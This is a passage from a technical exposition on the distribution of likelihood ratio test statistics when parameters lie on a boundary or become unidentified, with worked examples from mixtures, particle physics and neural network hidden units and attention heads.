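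Zero is a real boundary if the output weight can't change sign. Suppose a researcher trains a network on one data set, freezes the output weight $v$ at 1.5, and then fits the gate on new data. The product of the gate and $v$ can range only from 0 to 1.5. If the component doesn't help on the new data, the best unrestricted gate value is equally likely to fall above or below zero, and the boundary result applies. The gate's upper limit of 1 doesn't matter if its standard error is well below 1.

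The new data are essential because a $v$ estimated by maximum likelihood from the same data already has the sign that improves the fit. The best gate value is then 1, and the statistic is the same as if $v$ had been free, so the correct cutoff is again 3.84.

An attention head has many output weights, and if the analyst refits them all, adding a gate doesn't reduce the test to a single parameter. The gate only rescales weights that could already take any value, so the null hypothesis still sets all of them to zero. A separate problem is that the head's other weights, which determine $h$, have no effect on the model's output when the head is absent.

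### One parameter on the boundary

Chernoff (1954), in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*, worked out how the likelihood ratio statistic behaves when the true value lies on the boundary between the null and alternative hypotheses. Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests*, extended the theory to models with nuisance parameters. The result for one tested parameter follows from the same parabolic approximation to the log-likelihood that gives the ordinary chi-squared distribution.

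Let $\beta$ be a parameter that can't be negative and whose true value is zero. Let $\tilde\beta$ be its estimate without that restriction, and $I$ the Fisher information. In large samples, $Z = \sqrt{I}\,\tilde\beta$ has a standard normal distribution, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

If $Z$ is positive, the restriction makes no difference, and the statistic is $Z^2$, as in an ordinary test. If $Z$ is negative, the peak is outside the permitted range and the log-likelihood falls steadily as $\beta$ rises from zero. The best permitted value is zero, both models give the same fit, and the statistic is 0:

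$$\lambda = \begin{cases} Z^2 & \text{if } Z > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } Z \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The size of a normal variable is independent of its sign, so $Z^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom even when $Z$ is known to be positive. For any cutoff $c$ above zero,

$$P(\lambda > c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\chi^2_1 > c).$$

The cutoff for a test at the 5% level is 2.71, the value that an ordinary chi-squared variable exceeds 10% of the time. A statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.042 instead of 0.083. The test is equivalent to a one-sided normal test, whose cutoff of 1.645 is the square root of 2.71.

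Using 3.84 here is conservative, meaning that the test rejects a true null hypothesis 2.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It also reduces the test's power. If the true value is two standard errors above zero, the test detects it about 52% of the time with this cutoff, compared with about 64% with the correct one.

The restriction has to come from the meaning of the parameter or from a decision made before seeing the data. If an analyst sees a positive coefficient and only then rules out negative ones, halving the p-value isn't justified, because the analyst would have used a different test for the half of the data sets with negative estimates. An estimate of exactly zero is weak evidence that the true value is zero, because it occurs half the time when the null hypothesis is true and about 16% of the time when the true value is one standard error above zero.

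Self and Liang consider testing whether a single random effect, such as variation between groups, has zero variance. They also consider testing such a variance together with a parameter that can take either sign, such as the overall mean. The second parameter adds one degree of freedom to each half of the distribution, so the statistic is chi-squared with one degree of freedom half the time and with two the other half. The 5% cutoff is 5.14, compared with 5.99 for an ordinary test of two parameters.

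### Two tested parameters

If the null hypothesis sets two parameters to zero and neither can be negative, there are more possibilities, because either estimate, both or neither may be zero. Self and Liang draw the problem as a picture.

We can rescale the two parameters so that their unrestricted estimates are independent normal variables with variance 1. The two estimates are then the coordinates of a random point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The permitted values form a wedge, which statisticians call a cone, with its tip at the origin. The best permitted fit is the point in the wedge nearest to the random point, and the statistic is the squared distance from the origin to this best fit.

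If the random point is inside the wedge, both estimates are positive and the statistic has two degrees of freedom. If the point is outside the wedge but less than a right angle from the closer side, the nearest permitted point is on that side, so one estimate is zero and the statistic has one degree of freedom. Each side has a region like this, and together the two cover half the circle. If the point is anywhere else, the nearest permitted point is the tip, so both estimates and the statistic are zero.

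The weights of the three outcomes are therefore

$$P(0,\,1,\,2 \text{ degrees of freedom}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p,\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ p\right), \qquad p = \frac{1}{2\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{I_{12}}{\sqrt{I_{11}I_{22}}}\right).$$

The arccosine is the angle of the wedge, so $p$ is the share of the circle that the wedge covers. The $I$ terms are the entries of the Fisher information matrix for the two parameters. This kind of weighted mixture is called a chi-bar-squared distribution. "Zero degrees of freedom" means the statistic is exactly 0.

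When the estimates are uncorrelated, $I_{12}$ is zero, the wedge is a right angle, and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A statistic of 4.23 then has a p-value of

$$0.5\,P(\chi^2_1 > 4.23) + 0.25\,P(\chi^2_2 > 4.23) \approx 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.05,$$

so 4.23 is the 5% cutoff. These are the results for three correlations:

| Correlation of the estimates | Weights of 0, 1 and 2 degrees of freedom | Correct 5% cutoff | False positives with 2.71 | False positives with 5.99 |
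|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 3.82 | 9.3% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 4.23 | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | 4.58 | 13.6% | 2.4% |

The correct cutoff here stays between 2.71 and 5.14, even at the most extreme correlations. The ordinary cutoff for two parameters, 5.99, is always too high, so the test misses some real effects. The cutoff for one boundary parameter, 2.71, is always too low and produces too many false positives.

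### A nuisance parameter on the boundary

The calculation changes if only one of the two parameters is being tested. Suppose an analyst tests whether one variance is zero while estimating a second, and both are truly zero. The analyst still has to estimate the second variance in the smaller model, and it can't be negative either. Ignoring the second variance and using the half-and-half mixture works only if the two estimates are uncorrelated.

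Leonid Kopylev and Bimal Sinha derived the weights for a correlation $\rho$ that is zero or positive:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-q,\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ q\right), \qquad q = \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

In the picture, the null hypothesis restricts the parameters to the side of the wedge where the tested parameter is zero. The statistic is the squared distance from the random point to that side, minus its squared distance to the wedge. A positive correlation $\rho$ makes the wedge wider than a right angle by $\arcsin\rho$. If the random point falls in the part of the wedge more than a right angle from the null side, the nearest null point is the tip. Imposing the null hypothesis then sets both estimates to zero, so the statistic has two degrees of freedom although the analyst is testing only one parameter.

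The table shows the false positive rates for the two cutoffs an analyst would probably choose. The formula doesn't apply to the negative correlation, so those rates come from integrating over the regions in the picture.

| Correlation | Correct 5% cutoff | False positives with 2.71 | False positives with 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | about 1.9 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 2.71 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 7.2% | 3.7% |
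| 0.8 | 3.71 | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.95 | 3.99 | 10.2% | 5.4% |

At any positive correlation, the 2.71 cutoff gives too many false positives. The ordinary cutoff of 3.84 is conservative until the correlation reaches about 0.88, and above that it also gives too many. In *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Likelihood Ratio Test*, Kopylev and Sinha (2011) responded to geneticists who believed that the ordinary chi-squared test could only be too conservative at a boundary. They wrote that the test "may often be anti-conservative" when nuisance parameters are on the boundary. With one tested parameter and one nuisance parameter, this happens only at very high correlations, and the false positive rate reaches 6.2% at most. The more serious risk is correcting for one boundary parameter and overlooking the other.

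### The dispute over Cases 7 and 8

Kopylev and Sinha's results seemed to contradict Self and Liang's in both two-parameter problems, Self and Liang's Case 7 (both parameters under test) and Case 8 (one of them a nuisance parameter). In *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic*, Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin (2025) found that the results do not actually conflict in Case 7, and that Self and Liang (1987) had made a mistake in Case 8.

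In Case 7, Kopylev and Sinha thought that a misprint had swapped the weights for zero and two degrees of freedom. But Self and Liang had written their formula in terms of the information matrix, while Kopylev and Sinha used the correlation of the estimates. The covariance matrix of the estimates is the inverse of the information matrix, and inverting a two-by-two matrix reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entry:

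$$\rho = -\frac{I_{12}}{\sqrt{I_{11}I_{22}}}.$$

If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio in Self and Liang's formula is −0.5. Its arccosine is 120 degrees, a third of a circle, so two degrees of freedom get a weight of 1/3. Kopylev and Sinha's formula uses the arccosine of +0.5, which is 60 degrees, and gives zero degrees of freedom a weight of 1/6. The two results agree because one degree of freedom has a weight of 1/2, and the three weights sum to 1. An analyst who uses the wrong sign in either formula will swap the weights for zero and two degrees of freedom.

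In Case 8, Self and Liang drew the alternative hypothesis as a half-plane instead of a wedge. This let the nuisance parameter become negative under the alternative, although the model forbids it. In three of their six regions, the larger model then appeared to fit better than the smaller one, and the statistic did not have a chi-squared distribution. With the correct wedge and a positive correlation, both models have the same nearest point in those regions, so the statistic is 0 there and its overall distribution is Kopylev and Sinha's mixture.

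### Negative correlation

Self and Liang were still right that a boundary nuisance parameter can produce something other than a mixture of chi-squared distributions. This happens when the correlation is negative. The formula for $q$ then gives a negative weight, which can't be a probability. In the picture, the wedge is narrower than a right angle. For some points beside it, the nearest permitted point lies on one side of the wedge under the null hypothesis and on the other side under the alternative. The difference between the two squared distances doesn't have a chi-squared distribution.

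Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues propose an approximation that keeps the negative weight and adds the missing probability back close to zero. For a statistic $x$ that isn't close to zero, the p-value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(\chi^2_1 > x) + q\,P(\chi^2_2 > x), \qquad q < 0.$$

They compared it with 100,000 simulated data sets of 250 observations at each of several negative correlations, and it matched the 5% and 1% cutoffs to within simulation error. The distribution from the 1987 paper put too much probability on large values. The half-and-half mixture was close at weak correlations but became more conservative as the correlation grew more negative.

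The approximation is unreliable for very small p-values. For example, when the correlation is −0.8 and the statistic is 6, it gives a negative p-value of about −0.0002. An analyst who needs accurate p-values in this range should integrate over the regions or simulate the distribution.

### Finding the right correlation

The correct formula depends on the sign of the correlation, which can change when the analyst estimates more parameters. Bertinelli Salucci, Reiersrud and colleagues (2025), in *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic*, show this with a problem from particle physics. Physicists record the energies of particles and look for two peaks above a smooth background. The expected number of particles in each peak can't be negative, and the null hypothesis is that there are no peaks.

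If the background is known exactly, the two peak sizes compete to explain the same surplus of particles. A larger estimate for one tends to mean a smaller estimate for the other, and in their example the correlation is −0.37. When they also estimated the level and shape of the background from the data, the correlation became +0.55. The relevant information matrix is what remains after allowing for the other parameters:

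$$I_{\text{eff}} = I_{\psi\psi} - I_{\psi\eta}\,I_{\eta\eta}^{-1}\,I_{\eta\psi}.$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the two peak sizes and $\eta$ for the background parameters. The second term subtracts the information about the peak sizes that is lost because the background is also uncertain.

Suppose a test of one peak treats the other as a nuisance parameter. With a cutoff of 2.71, the formulas give a false positive rate of about 3.4% when the background is known and 7.4% when it isn't. Estimating the background parameters turns a conservative test into one with too many false positives, even though those parameters are not on a boundary.

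When the researchers also tested both peaks together in 100,000 simulated experiments, the mixture for two tested parameters fitted well only with the adjusted information matrix. They note that searches for pairs of gamma-ray lines often use the half-and-half mixture, which overstates the evidence for a signal, and that at least one search used the ordinary chi-squared distribution, which understates it.

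The mixture also depended on how they defined a larger sample. If the sample grows because the expected background count grows, the extra background hides the peak, and the information about it shrinks towards zero. They therefore wrote the model in terms of particles per unit of observing time and let the observing time increase, so that the information grows with the data, as the theory requires.

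### Many parameters

With $K$ tested parameters on the boundary and uncorrelated estimates, each estimate is positive half the time, independently of the others. The statistic is the sum of the squares of the positive ones, so the weights come from the binomial distribution:

$$w_j = 2^{-K}\binom{K}{j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the probability of $j$ degrees of freedom. For ten parameters, the average number of degrees of freedom is five and the 5% cutoff is about 11.8. The ordinary chi-squared test uses a cutoff of 18.3, which would reject a true null hypothesis only about 0.4% of the time.

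Correlated estimates need different weights. *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters* (Lee, Bhattacharya and Subba Rao, 2026) gives an explicit expression for these weights for any number of tested parameters, provided that no nuisance parameter is on the boundary. Each set of estimates that could be positive while the rest are zero has a weight, which is the product of two normal probabilities. The first is the probability that the estimates in the set are positive when the analyst fixes the rest at zero. The second is the probability that raising any of the rest above zero wouldn't improve the fit. Ten parameters have 1,024 such sets, so the calculation quickly becomes long.

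This scheme fails when nuisance parameters are on the boundary, because both models then have restrictions and imposing the null hypothesis can change which nuisance estimates are positive. The exception is again when the estimates are uncorrelated. Bertinelli Salucci (2026), in *Asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic with inequality-constrained nuisance parameters*, proves that the nuisance parameters then cancel out. If $m$ of the $K$ parameters are nuisance parameters, the analyst uses the binomial weights for the remaining $K - m$.

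For correlated estimates, Bertinelli Salucci offers two approximations. With one nuisance parameter, the analyst computes the weights as if all $K$ parameters were under test, then adds the change that would occur if the estimates were uncorrelated. In simulations with four, seven and ten parameters and mild positive correlations, the actual false positive rate of a 5% test never fell below about 4.5%. The errors were larger when the correlations were strong.

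The approximation for several nuisance parameters is less reliable. With four parameters, three of them nuisance parameters, a 5% test had a false positive rate of about 6.4% when the correlations were mild and 9.5% when they were strong. With ten parameters and mild correlations, the rate was about 9%. Bertinelli Salucci warns that the method tends to underestimate the probability of large values.

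The two-parameter case suggests why. The approximation gets its degrees of freedom by counting the tested parameters with positive estimates, after allowing for overlap with the nuisance parameters. With one tested parameter, that count is at most one. But the exact distribution has two degrees of freedom with probability $q$, because imposing the null hypothesis can force the nuisance estimate to zero as well. At a correlation of 0.8, this mismatch alone would raise the false positive rate of a 5% test to about 7%.

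### Nuisance parameters near the boundary

All these formulas assume that the analyst knows which true values are exactly zero. The null hypothesis specifies this for the tested parameters but not for nuisance parameters. Self and Liang pointed out that the large-sample distribution changes abruptly when a nuisance parameter moves off the boundary. At a correlation of 0.8, the correct cutoff is 3.71 if the nuisance parameter is zero and 2.71 if it is any positive number. In a real sample, the cutoff changes gradually with the number of standard errors between the parameter and zero.

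Shedden and Ekvall (2026), in *Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics*, study this problem for the score test. A score test uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the null value of the tested parameter. A steep slope means that moving away from the null value would improve the fit. With one tested and one nuisance parameter, they show that the usual statistic behaves like

$$R^* = Z_\psi + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}\,\min(Z_\lambda + h,\ 0),$$

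where $Z_\psi$ and $Z_\lambda$ are independent standard normal variables, $\kappa$ is the correlation between the slopes for the two parameters, and $h$ is the nuisance parameter's distance from its boundary in standardised units. If $h$ is 3, the second term is almost always zero and an ordinary normal test works. If $h$ is 0, the second term is present half the time. With $\kappa = 0.9$, a test that should reject 5% of true null hypotheses would then reject about 22%.

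With more data, the analyst can estimate the nuisance parameter more precisely, but the uncertainty about $h$ stays at about one unit, because $h$ measures the parameter's distance in units that shrink at the same rate as the error of the estimate.

When one parameter is at or near the edge of its permitted range, some tests of another parameter can become unreliable while others remain accurate. Shedden and Ekvall simulated counts from a model that allows more zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts. They tested the Poisson mean, which was not on a boundary, while the probability of an extra zero was at or near its lower limit of zero. In the worst case, the score test's 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean only 79.2% of the time, while the likelihood ratio test's intervals contained it at least 94.7% of the time.

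One remedy is to let the nuisance estimate cross the boundary. A slightly negative probability of an extra zero describes data with fewer zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts. It can't be read literally as a probability, but the formula still gives valid probabilities for the counts. If the true value is far enough inside the extended range, the score statistic again has a chi-squared distribution, and the analyst doesn't need to know $h$. This works only if the likelihood makes sense beyond the boundary. For other models, Shedden and Ekvall give conditions under which a modified score statistic works even when the nuisance estimate stays within its original range.

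Lee and colleagues show that the problem also affects confidence intervals for unrestricted parameters. If the estimate of such a parameter is correlated with that of a parameter on or near a boundary, its distribution becomes skewed and can have two peaks. A normal approximation can then give an interval with the wrong coverage.

### When the model is wrong

The chi-bar-squared results also assume that the larger model contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, the variance of the estimates can differ from what the curvature of the log-likelihood implies. Lee and colleagues show that the statistic's distribution is then still a mixture over the same sets of positive estimates, but its parts are no longer chi-squared.

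Suppose an analyst tests a single parameter and treats words from the same document as independent observations, and the true variance of the estimate is twice what the curvature implies. The estimate is still zero half the time, but otherwise the test statistic is distributed as twice a chi-squared variable. The cutoff of 2.71 then gives a false positive rate of about 12%, and even the supposedly conservative cutoff of 3.84 gives about 8%. Correcting for the boundary is therefore not enough to control the false positive rate if the data are less informative than the likelihood implies.

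## When other parameters lose their meaning at zero

An analyst can often correct for a boundary because the other parameters keep their meaning when the tested one is zero, but in a neural network they may lose it. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights have no effect on any prediction, so no amount of data can determine them. Wilks' theorem then fails even if the analyst refits both networks and finds the best fit for each. The paired comparison used in zeroing experiments avoids this problem because it treats the weights as fixed and tests only the average change in loss.

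### Weights that stop mattering

A hidden unit with input weight $w$, constant term $c$ and output weight $v$ contributes $v f(wx + c)$ to the output. If $v = 0$, the contribution is zero for every $w$ and $c$, so $w$ and $c$ are unidentified. For example, input weights of 1 and 50 give identical predictions.

An attention head has more weights that can lose their meaning. Its contribution at position $i$ is

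$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the query and key matrices. In the smallest GPT-2, each of these four matrices has 49,152 weights per head. If the output matrix is zero, the 147,456 weights in the other three have no effect.

If the value and output matrices are both zero, the query and key weights are unidentified. Changing either the value or the output matrix alone also has no effect, because the other is still zero. The log-likelihood is therefore flat to first order in every direction, and the Fisher information about all the head's weights is zero.

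The difficulty depends on which weights the hypothesis sets to zero. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) recommends Wald tests, which compare a squared estimate with its estimated variance and use a chi-squared cutoff. One of its tests sets all the weights from one input variable to zero. The hidden units still receive the other inputs, so their remaining weights keep their meaning if the network has no surplus units. The paper also offers the test for any single weight. When the hypothesis sets an output weight to zero, the variance formula fails because it requires inverting an information matrix that has lost rank.

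### One hidden unit

The simplest example has one input and one hidden unit:

$$y = b\tanh(wx) + \text{noise}.$$

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The null hypothesis is $b = 0$. For any fixed $w$, $\tanh(wx)$ is an ordinary predictor and $b$ is its regression coefficient. If the noise is normal with a known variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood ratio statistic is

$$\lambda(w) = \frac{\big(\sum_i y_i\tanh(wx_i)\big)^2}{\sigma^2\sum_i\tanh^2(wx_i)},$$

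which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom under the null hypothesis. When the analyst also fits $w$, the statistic becomes the largest of these values, $\sup_w \lambda(w)$. Suppose $\lambda(w)$ is 1.2 at $w = 0.1$, 2.9 at $w = 1$ and 4.3 at $w = 10$. An analyst who had fixed $w$ at 1 in advance would not reject the null hypothesis, but fitting $w$ gives a statistic of at least 4.3, which is above the usual cutoff of 3.84.

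If the search over $w$ amounted to ten independent tests, at least one statistic would exceed 3.84 with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The table shows how the correct cutoff rises with the number of independent tests.

| Independent chances | False positives with 3.84 | Correct 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.84 |
| 10 | 40% | 7.84 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 16.4 |

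In this example the chances are far from independent. When $w$ is close to zero, $\tanh(wx)$ is nearly a straight line, and when $w$ is very large it is nearly a step at $x = 0$. If the inputs are standard normal, the line and the step have a correlation of 0.80, and the other shapes lie between them. The 3.84 cutoff then gives between 8% and 10% false positives. The correct cutoff is about 5, so counting $w$ as a second degree of freedom, which raises the cutoff to 5.99, would overcorrect.

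### Surplus hidden units

The problem is worse if the unit also has a constant term, because the step can then occur anywhere along the input. *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) studies networks with one input and $H$ tanh units, each with a constant term and unrestricted weights. The true function needs only $K$ units, so $H - K$ are surplus. Let $L_n$ be the network's highest log-likelihood on $n$ observations minus the log-likelihood of the true distribution. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice such a difference.

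With at least one surplus unit, $L_n$ has no finite limit:

$$P(L_n \le M) \to 0 \quad\text{for every } M.$$

With at least two surplus units, there is a constant $\delta > 0$ such that

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P\big(L_n \ge \delta\log n\big) > 0 .$$

So $L_n$ grows at least as fast as $\log n$. The results cover normally distributed and yes-or-no outcomes. They also apply to a comparison with a fitted network of exactly $K$ units, because that network's advantage over the truth stays finite.

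The proof for two surplus units uses pairs of units that together form a bump:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\xi(x-t+h)) - \tanh(\xi(x-t-h))\big].$$

As $\xi$ increases, this approaches 1 for $x$ between $t-h$ and $t+h$, and 0 elsewhere. The best height for the bump matches the average noise in that interval. Bumps over separate intervals fit separate parts of the noise, so they provide nearly independent chances of a good fit. The largest of $m$ independent squared standard normal variables is roughly $2\log m$. With more data, the intervals can be narrower and still contain enough observations. If the number of separate intervals grows as a power of $n$, the maximum grows in proportion to $\log n$.

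A single surplus unit can form a step near the edge of the data, though not a narrow bump. A step that separates the 10 smallest inputs from the rest fits the noise in those 10 observations. A step after the 100 smallest inputs fits mostly different noise, and the correlation between the two fits is about 0.32. The number of step positions whose fits are only weakly correlated grows with $\log n$, so the largest improvement in fit grows with $\log\log n$. Fukumizu cites this rate for the case where the unit is an exact step and the true function is zero.

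These rates don't provide a usable cutoff. Between a thousand and a million observations, $\log n$ rises from 6.9 to 13.8, while $\log\log n$ rises from 1.9 to 2.6. The constant $\delta$ is unspecified, and the proof uses fewer than $n^{1/11}$ bumps, so at most three for a million observations. The theorem shows that no fixed cutoff can work for every sample size, but it doesn't establish how wrong a particular cutoff is for a particular data set.

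### Bounded weights

The divergence requires weights that can grow without limit, since a step or narrow bump needs steep units. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, argued that bounds are natural because computers can only store bounded numbers. With bounds and some further conditions, the statistic has a finite limit, the largest value of a squared Gaussian process:

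$$\lambda \to \sup_{S}\,\max(W_S, 0)^2 .$$

A Gaussian process is a collection of jointly normal variables. This one has a variable $W_S$ for each direction $S$ in which the surplus parameters can change the model's predictions.

However, the theorem also requires every output weight to be at least a small distance from zero, so a surplus unit must duplicate another unit instead of having an output weight of zero. For example, two units with the same input weights and output weights of 0.4 and 0.6 contribute the same output as one unit with an output weight of 1, and so do units with output weights of 0.3 and 0.7. How the weight is divided between them is therefore unidentified. The theorem covers duplicate units like these, but not the hypothesis that a unit's output weight is zero.

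A more general result does allow extra terms to vanish while their other parameters vary within a bounded range. Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, showed that under suitable conditions the reduction in the sum of squared errors, relative to the true function, approaches

$$\sigma^2\,\sup_{d\in\mathcal{D}} W(d)^2 .$$

Each $d$ is a direction in which the fitted function can move away from the true one, with all directions scaled to the same size, and $W(d)$ measures how well the noise matches that direction. In a regular model with $k$ parameters, the directions form a sphere in $k$ dimensions, and the largest squared match has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The directions for a surplus unit form a curved set that extends into many more dimensions. The limit is finite only if this set isn't too varied, which statisticians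 call the Donsker property.

With bounds, the cutoff depends on the range of input weights allowed for the vanishing unit, so there is no universal table of cutoffs. Because the statistic diverges without bounds, the cutoff grows without limit as the range widens. Two analysts with the same data but different bounds could therefore reach different conclusions.

A finite limit is still useful for choosing the number of hidden units. Rynkiewicz proved in a 2010 paper that, under the paper's conditions, a penalty that increases with the sample size $n$ selects the correct number with probability approaching 1. The Bayesian information criterion uses such a penalty, subtracting half of $\log n$ from the log-likelihood for each parameter. With unbounded weights and two surplus units, the improvement from fitting noise also grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, so the proof no longer works.

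### Simulated null distributions

In *Null Distribution Of The Likelihood Ratio Statistic For Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Landsittel, Singh and colleagues (2002) simulated the statistic. Each data set had 2,000 observations, two to five inputs, and a yes-or-no outcome unrelated to the inputs. They fitted networks with 2, 5 or 10 hidden units and compared each with a model containing only a constant. Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, kept the weights from growing too far.

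If the parameter count gave the right degrees of freedom, it would match the average statistic. These were the averages in eight of their settings:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Extra parameters | Average statistic, on-off inputs | Average statistic, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 2.8 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 70 | 28.8 | 128.5 |

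The parameter count can be far too high or far too low to use as the test's degrees of freedom. Five on-off inputs have only 32 possible combinations, so even a network with unlimited flexibility can use at most 31 degrees of freedom beyond the constant. With normal inputs, the same network can fit many more patterns in the noise. A chi-squared test with 70 degrees of freedom has a 5% cutoff of 90.5, well below the test statistic's average of 128.5, so it would reject almost every true null hypothesis.

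Landsittel and colleagues then used the average statistic as the degrees of freedom. This worked fairly well for the comparison with a constant. A nominal 5% test had an average false positive rate of 3.6% with normal inputs and 6.0% with on-off inputs.

The adjustment failed when they tested individual normal inputs. They compared networks with all five inputs to networks without the fifth, using data in which none of the inputs affected the outcome. Even with degrees of freedom matched to the average, the false positive rate was 19.5% for two hidden units, 20.5% for five and 23.0% for ten.

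Imperfect fitting probably contributed. For two hidden units, the difference had an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5. A chi-squared variable with that average would have a standard deviation of about 3.0. A spread this large suggests that the smaller network sometimes fitted better than the larger one, which is impossible if both fits are true maxima. Landsittel and colleagues note that their fits were only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. The simulations therefore describe the results of a practical fitting program, not the exact likelihood ratio statistic.

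### Effective degrees of freedom

Later work treats the average statistic as one measure of a network's effective degrees of freedom, or how much freedom it has to fit the data. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, compared it with two alternatives:

- Generalized degrees of freedom measure how much each prediction changes when the observed outcome for that case changes, added up over all cases. In linear regression, the total equals the number of coefficients.
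- A cross-validation measure subtracts the log-likelihood on held-out data from the log-likelihood on the data used for fitting.

They simulated 200 yes-or-no outcomes, each with a 30% chance of "yes", that were unrelated to the inputs. With two on-off inputs and two hidden units, the three measures nearly agreed, at 3.1 for the average statistic, 3.7 for generalized degrees of freedom and 3.2 for cross-validation. With eight normally distributed inputs and ten hidden units, they were 219, 178 and 404, all more than the network's 101 parameters. Perfectly memorising the outcomes would give an average statistic of about 244, so the larger network had nearly memorised the noise.

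Weight decay also had a large effect on the statistic. With two normal inputs and ten hidden units, its average fell from 47.0 at a decay of 0.01 to 13.6 at 0.05 and 7.1 at 0.1, although the network had 41 parameters in every case. A researcher can't work out the degrees of freedom from the architecture alone, because they also depend on the inputs, the sample size and the training settings.

Zhou and Landsittel prefer generalized degrees of freedom because the measure doesn't assume that the likelihood is correct and varied less between simulations. Those are good reasons to use it to describe a network's flexibility, but the measure isn't enough for a significance test, which needs the whole null distribution of a difference between two networks. The 2002 simulations show that matching the average of that distribution can leave a false positive rate four times too high.

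### A theorem for several failures at once

Ekvall and colleagues give the limit for models in which the tested parameters may be on a boundary, other parameters are unidentified, and the information matrix loses rank at some values of the unidentified ones. Let $t$ stand for the unidentified parameters. Fixing $t$ reduces the problem to the boundary problem of the previous section, so the statistic has a chi-bar-squared distribution. Fitting $t$ gives the largest statistic over all its values:

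$$\lambda \to \sup_t\, \big\lVert P_{\Delta(t)}Z(t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

For each $t$, $Z(t)$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables, $\Delta(t)$ is the cone of permitted values, and $P_{\Delta(t)}$ projects a vector onto the nearest point in that cone. The squared lengths of the projections are correlated across $t$ and together form a chi-bar-squared process. Under the theorem's conditions, the formula stays the same when the information matrix loses rank at isolated values of $t$.

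One of their examples is a mixture of two normal populations with variance 1. The first has mean 0, the second has mean $t$, and the null hypothesis is that the second population's share is zero. For a fixed $t$, the share is an ordinary boundary parameter, and its statistic is $\max(Z(t),0)^2$. The correlation between the variables for two possible means is

$$\rho(t,t') = \frac{e^{tt'}-1}{\sqrt{(e^{t^2}-1)(e^{t'^2}-1)}} .$$

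The correlation is 0.67 for means of 1 and 2, but only 0.16 for means of 1 and 3. A wider range of possible means therefore adds more chances that are nearly independent. The theorem assumes the analyst has bounded this range.

Another example is equivalent to a small neural network, although Ekvall and colleagues present it as a model with a change point:

$$y = a + b\max(x-t,\,0) + \text{noise}.$$

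The function $\max(x-t, 0)$ is a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero until $x$ passes the threshold $t$ and then rises in a straight line. The output weight $b$ can have either sign, so zero is not on the boundary of its range. When $b$ is zero, $t$ is unidentified. In this design, half the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other half are exactly 1. For large samples, the test statistic is distributed as the largest of a set of correlated chi-squared variables with one degree of freedom, one for each threshold. The variables at the two ends of the range have a correlation of 0.77, so searching over thresholds raises the statistic only modestly. As in the tanh example, the usual cutoff is too low, but not by as much as ten independent chances would imply.

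The theorem can give the wrong answer if the analyst writes the null hypothesis differently. In the mixture, the second population also makes no difference when its mean is zero, whatever its share. Applying the formula to the hypothesis $t = 0$, with the share unidentified, gives a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This distribution accounts only for very small shifts in the mean, not for the search over larger ones. Ekvall and colleagues trace the error to an approximation that fails when the share is close to zero, which violates one of their conditions. The unit $b\tanh(wx)$ carries the same risk because it disappears when either $b$ or $w$ is zero. A formula based on small values of $w$ would account only for the straight-line shape.

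### A weight vector in polar coordinates

An unidentified parameter on its own doesn't prove that the chi-squared distribution is wrong. Ekvall and colleagues show this with a regular model that has two parameters, both zero under the null hypothesis. These could be the weights of two ordinary predictors in a regression. Instead of using the two weights, the analyst can describe them by the length $r$ and angle $t$ of the vector they form:

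$$(\eta_1,\eta_2) = r(\cos t,\ \sin t), \qquad r \ge 0 .$$

The length can't be negative, so zero is on its boundary. The angle has no meaning when the length is zero. The problem now seems to have both difficulties, although the model contains the same distributions as before.

After rescaling the weights so that their estimates are independent with variance 1, let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two standard normal variables. For a fixed angle, the statistic is

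$$\max(Z_1\cos t + Z_2\sin t,\ 0)^2 ,$$

which follows the half-and-half mixture for one boundary parameter. If $Z_1 = 1.5$ and $Z_2 = 2$, the statistic is 2.25 at 0 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees. It reaches its maximum of 6.25 at about 53 degrees, where the angle matches the direction of the point (1.5, 2). In general,

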